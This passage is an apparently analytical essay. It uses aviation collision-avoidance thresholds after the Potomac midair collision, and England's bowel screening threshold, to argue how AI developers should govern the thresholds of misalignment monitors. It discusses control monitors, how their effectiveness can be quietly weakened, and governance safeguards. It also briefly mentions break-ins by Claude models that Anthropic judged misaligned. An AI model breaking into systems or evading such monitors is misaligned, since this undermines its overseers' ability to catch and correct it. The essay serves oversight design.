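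The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes failures well beyond the alarm. The FAA had allowed a helicopter route to run beneath an approach path, and controllers depended heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. The jet did have a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which issued a traffic advisory about 19 seconds before impact. But the airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on that warning alone, and this crew was busy with a demanding approach at night. TCAS never issued a resolution advisory, which would have told them to climb or descend, because it blocks these below 900 feet during a descent.

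When engineers chose these limits, the equipment could not detect whether another aircraft was in the air or on the ground, so aircraft waiting to take off triggered advisories in aircraft that were about to land. Newer transponders, the radio units that answer TCAS, can report that an aircraft is on the ground, which would remove many of these false alarms, but the limits did not change. ACAS Xa, the airliner version of the system designed to succeed TCAS, has the same limits because, according to the aviation news service The Air Current, its designers wanted it to match what pilots already knew from TCAS. But when investigators asked five pilots at the airline, only one knew the altitude at which resolution advisories stop.

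Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the NTSB, with at least 100 runs of each version to allow for errors in the position data. These are the estimated effects on the risk of a near mid-air collision:

| Equipment and limits | Result |
|---|---|
| TCAS, with resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet | Risk falls by more than 65% |
| ACAS Xa, with existing limits | Traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier, but still no resolution advisory |
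| ACAS Xa, with resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet | Risk falls by more than 90% |
| Jet unchanged, helicopter carries ACAS Xr, a version still in development | Risk falls by more than 50% |

The simulated pilots obeyed every resolution advisory within seconds, but The Air Current cites FAA figures that put real pilots' compliance at 65% for advisories to climb and 70% for advisories to descend, with much lower rates near the ground. If pilots who ignored the advisory gained nothing from it, 65% compliance would reduce the 90% benefit to about 59%.

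A larger limitation is that Lincoln Laboratory simulated only one encounter, which was already known to have ended in disaster. The results suggest what harm lower limits could have prevented that night, but not how many safe landings they would interrupt.

The alarms that did work around the airport had been sounding for years. Pilots within ten nautical miles of it received about 15 resolution advisories a month, and helicopters routinely triggered them. An automatic FAA system that looks for risky encounters produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the reports as a near mid-air collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. After a near miss in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers had proposed moving or closing the helicopter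 route, but the FAA did neither.

Frequent alarms in one place can therefore mean the place is dangerous. A developer whose monitor keeps flagging the same kind of task should examine the task before changing the monitor.

### The dispute over lowering the limits

The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether it could safely lower the limits in ACAS Xa and, if so, to require the change on every aircraft that must carry TCAS. Experts at the investigators' hearing generally agreed that this newer system might be better at recognising real threats near the ground. But aircraft that low may struggle to climb or descend quickly enough, and pilots are already busy with the most delicate part of the flight. Crews might also have to switch between aircraft with old and new limits. According to The Air Current, rewriting the technical standard would also further delay a system that no airline yet uses.

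Pilots seem to favour lowering the limits. *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* (Rorie and Sadler, 2026) describes how two NASA researchers showed 12 airline and business jet pilots a series of imaginary encounters. The proposed limits were 500 feet on approach, down from 900, and 400 feet on departure, down from 1,100. All 12 pilots wanted the limits changed, provided that nuisance alarms did not increase drastically. Some feared that more false advisories would make pilots distrust the whole system.

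This is weak evidence that lower limits would work. Rorie and Sadler point out that they presented the exercise as a response to the Washington crash and included no nuisance alarms, so the pilots never experienced the problem they were worried about.

The proposed 500-foot limit might not have helped in Washington either, because the aircraft collided at about 300 feet. At the rate of descent in NASA's examples, an airliner takes about 16 seconds to descend from 500 feet to 300, and at low altitude TCAS issues a resolution advisory about 15 seconds before the predicted collision. The airliner could therefore have dropped below the limit, where advisories are blocked, just before one was due. The large benefits in the NTSB's simulations came from a limit of 300 feet, which leaves a pilot much less room to manoeuvre.

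The decision is still open. The FAA replied in May 2026 that it would update the standards, possibly including the altitudes, but The Air Current reported that the agency did not commit to requiring ACAS X. A House bill would give the FAA 180 days to evaluate the hazards and benefits, including false and nuisance alerts, according to a March summary by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026). The NTSB objected that the House's proposals only partly followed its recommendations, because they called for a study but did not ensure that aircraft would get the lower limits if the study supported them. Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that by 18 November House and Senate negotiators had agreed on requirements for equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions, but were still discussing provisions for military aircraft.

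Studying a change before making it is reasonable here, because unnecessary advisories during landing could cause accidents. A better time for that study was when transponders first began to report that an aircraft was on the ground, but nobody had the job of noticing that the original reason for the limits had weakened.

### Counting what a change would lose

*Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) examined 36,689 resolution advisories from 2008 and 2009 in the airspace around Boston, Philadelphia, New York, Dallas and southern California. Some aviation organisations wanted fewer advisories, and the totals seemed to support that. About 66% came from aircraft passing at a normal vertical distance of 500 feet, and another 7% from aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart, so nearly three quarters were probably the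 result of ordinary, safe flying.

These advisories occurred because TCAS treats any vertical gap below 600 feet as too small, while controllers routinely let certain aircraft pass 500 feet apart. Lowering the threshold to 450 feet would have removed most of the advisories.

Olszta and Olson did not recommend that. They first checked what the advisories had instructed pilots to do. Only about 15% of the advisories from normal spacing called for a climb or descent. Most of the rest called for keeping the current vertical speed or making a small adjustment. Only about 4,000 of the 36,689 advisories, or 11%, therefore came from normal spacing and disrupted the flight with a climb or descent.

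The designers of TCAS included the mild advisories deliberately. If one of two aircraft 500 feet apart suddenly starts to climb towards the other at 1,500 feet per minute, it closes the gap in 20 seconds, so TCAS warns pilots at that spacing not to change their vertical speed. Olszta and Olson concluded that anyone proposing to reduce these advisories must consider the effect on safety, and suggested that more precise tracking might remove some of them without changing the threshold. They also found that advisories from 1,000-foot spacing clustered at particular points on arrival and departure routes.

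Their method would suit an AI developer with too many alarms. Before changing the threshold, the developer could sort the alarms by cause and measure how much work each type creates. If a reviewer can dismiss most false alarms in ten seconds, the developer may gain less from a stricter threshold than it would expect from the total number of alarms.

England's bowel cancer screening programme has moved its threshold in the other direction. People send in a stool sample, a laboratory measures the blood in it, and the programme offers anyone above the threshold a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. When England introduced the current test in 2019, it set the threshold at 120 micrograms of blood protein per gram of stool. The UK's screening advisers had recommended 20 the year before, but about 8% of people in an English pilot had tested positive at that level, far more than hospitals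 could examine.

Scotland had started at 80 in 2017. In early 2026, NHS England announced that England would also move to 80, in stages, as hospitals became able to do more colonoscopies. The English programme had treated its first threshold as a compromise due to limited capacity, and lowered it as capacity grew. Because the recommended figure of 20 was public, anyone could see how large the compromise was. Publishing the recommended figure does not guarantee that a programme will reach it quickly, since England's new threshold is still four times as high.

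An AI developer with too few reviewers could do the same by publishing the threshold it uses, the one it would use with enough staff, and a date for reviewing the difference. Otherwise people may come to think the threshold reflects a judgement about risk rather than a shortage of reviewers.

### Who may change an AI threshold, and on what evidence

Before changing the threshold, a developer has to establish that the alarm was false. This is harder than in aviation, where radar tracks show how close two aircraft came. If Anthropic had raised a monitor's threshold based on its first, reassuring account of the break-ins by Claude models, it would have made the monitor worse at catching the behaviour it later judged to be misaligned. Developers should treat an alarm that staff cannot explain as unresolved, and should not use unresolved alarms to justify raising the threshold.

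The developer should then test the proposed threshold on stored scores, including those from confirmed cases and planted tests, and report how many false alarms the change removes and how many real cases it misses. For the invented detector, cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would avoid about 39 false alarms per 1,000 versions but miss three or four more misaligned ones. Suppose each alarm leads to a week of testing, the harm of a false alarm (C) is 1 unit, and the benefit of a true alarm (B) is 49. The change then avoids about 39 units of harm but gives up about 170 units of benefit, so the developer should reject it. If C and B were equal, the change would be right.

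The team that runs a monitor knows it best and should be able to propose changes to its threshold. If that team also has to deal with the false alarms, it should not approve changes alone, and neither should anyone responsible for the release date. For a monitor that pauses single sessions, a safety lead outside the team could approve a change within a day. For an alarm that can halt a training run, the people who originally committed to act on it should decide.

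A useful record of a threshold change would be short enough that Guam's managers could have written it on one page. It would give the old and new thresholds, the alarms that prompted the change, the replay results, the names of those who approved it, and the date on which the old threshold returns unless someone renews the change.

AI developers can also keep logging what the old threshold would have flagged, without alerting anyone, which is harder to arrange in a control tower. If reviewers examine a random sample of these silent alarms each month, they will find out whether the new threshold is missing real cases. The logging takes little extra computation because the detector has already calculated the scores.

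A developer may also need to act within hours, such as when a faulty update makes a monitor pause thousands of harmless sessions. Staff on duty should be able to silence the monitor for at most a day or two, and only if they add another check in the meantime, such as blocking the riskiest actions.

### How developers' policies allow for changes

Developers' published policies cover revisions to the policy itself in more detail than revisions to a detector. Under the versions of Anthropic's policy in force during 2025, the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, and the company published a log of the changes. This procedure is reasonably strong, but it was not meant to prevent the company from dropping a commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt development unilaterally, arguing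 that if careful developers stopped alone, the less careful ones would set the pace.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes an exception, written in advance, that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are more useful than a general right to amend the policy, because outsiders can ask whether the company met each one. But OpenAI makes all the judgements itself, and the exception concerns dangerous capabilities, so it does not address what happens after a false alarm about misalignment.

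California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a large developer that makes a material change to its published safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would expose a decision to drop a commitment, but only after it was made. It would probably not expose a change to a monitor's threshold, because frameworks rarely state those thresholds. A company could keep its promise to act on serious alarms and still make them much rarer by raising the threshold.

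### Flexibility or binding rules

The case for letting developers change thresholds is strong while detectors are new. Developers have measured few of the error rates that a good threshold depends on, and the first serious alarm may well come from a flaw in the detector. If it does, a rule that nobody could revise would force the company to halt work repeatedly for the same known mistake. Detectors also become less valid as models change, so developers have to be free to replace them. The Washington limits show the risk of treating any setting as permanent.

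The case for binding rules is that a company will want to weaken an alarm mainly when it has just stopped a valuable training run, rivals are close and staff can offer several innocent explanations. Suppose executives under that pressure correctly dismiss 90% of false alarms but also wrongly dismiss half of the true ones. The invented detector's sensitivity would fall from 90% to 45% in practice, even though nobody had changed its threshold. A commitment that the company can rewrite under that pressure provides little protection in the situation it was meant for.

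Supporters of flexibility can reply that a company facing a long halt over a doubtful alarm may abandon its whole commitment, leaving the public worse off than under a milder one. Anthropic's decision in February lends this some support, although the company acted because of its competitors, not a false alarm.

I don't expect either side to win this argument for all alarms, so the rules for changing a threshold should depend on what the alarm triggers. If the alarm only pauses a session, the developer can adjust the threshold often with little harm, as long as the monitor still catches a minimum share of planted cases. If it halts a training run, the developer should leave the threshold unchanged until a scheduled review, and any earlier change should require the agreement of someone outside the company who has seen the evidence.

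For these alarms, which are expensive to respond to, the most valuable rule is probably that a new threshold never applies to the alarm that prompted it. The company completes the promised pause and investigation before changing the threshold for future cases. It can still correct a bad detector, but doing so doesn't end the current pause. The rule causes at most one unnecessary response per mistake, and the company can limit the disruption in advance by promising a first pause of days instead of months.
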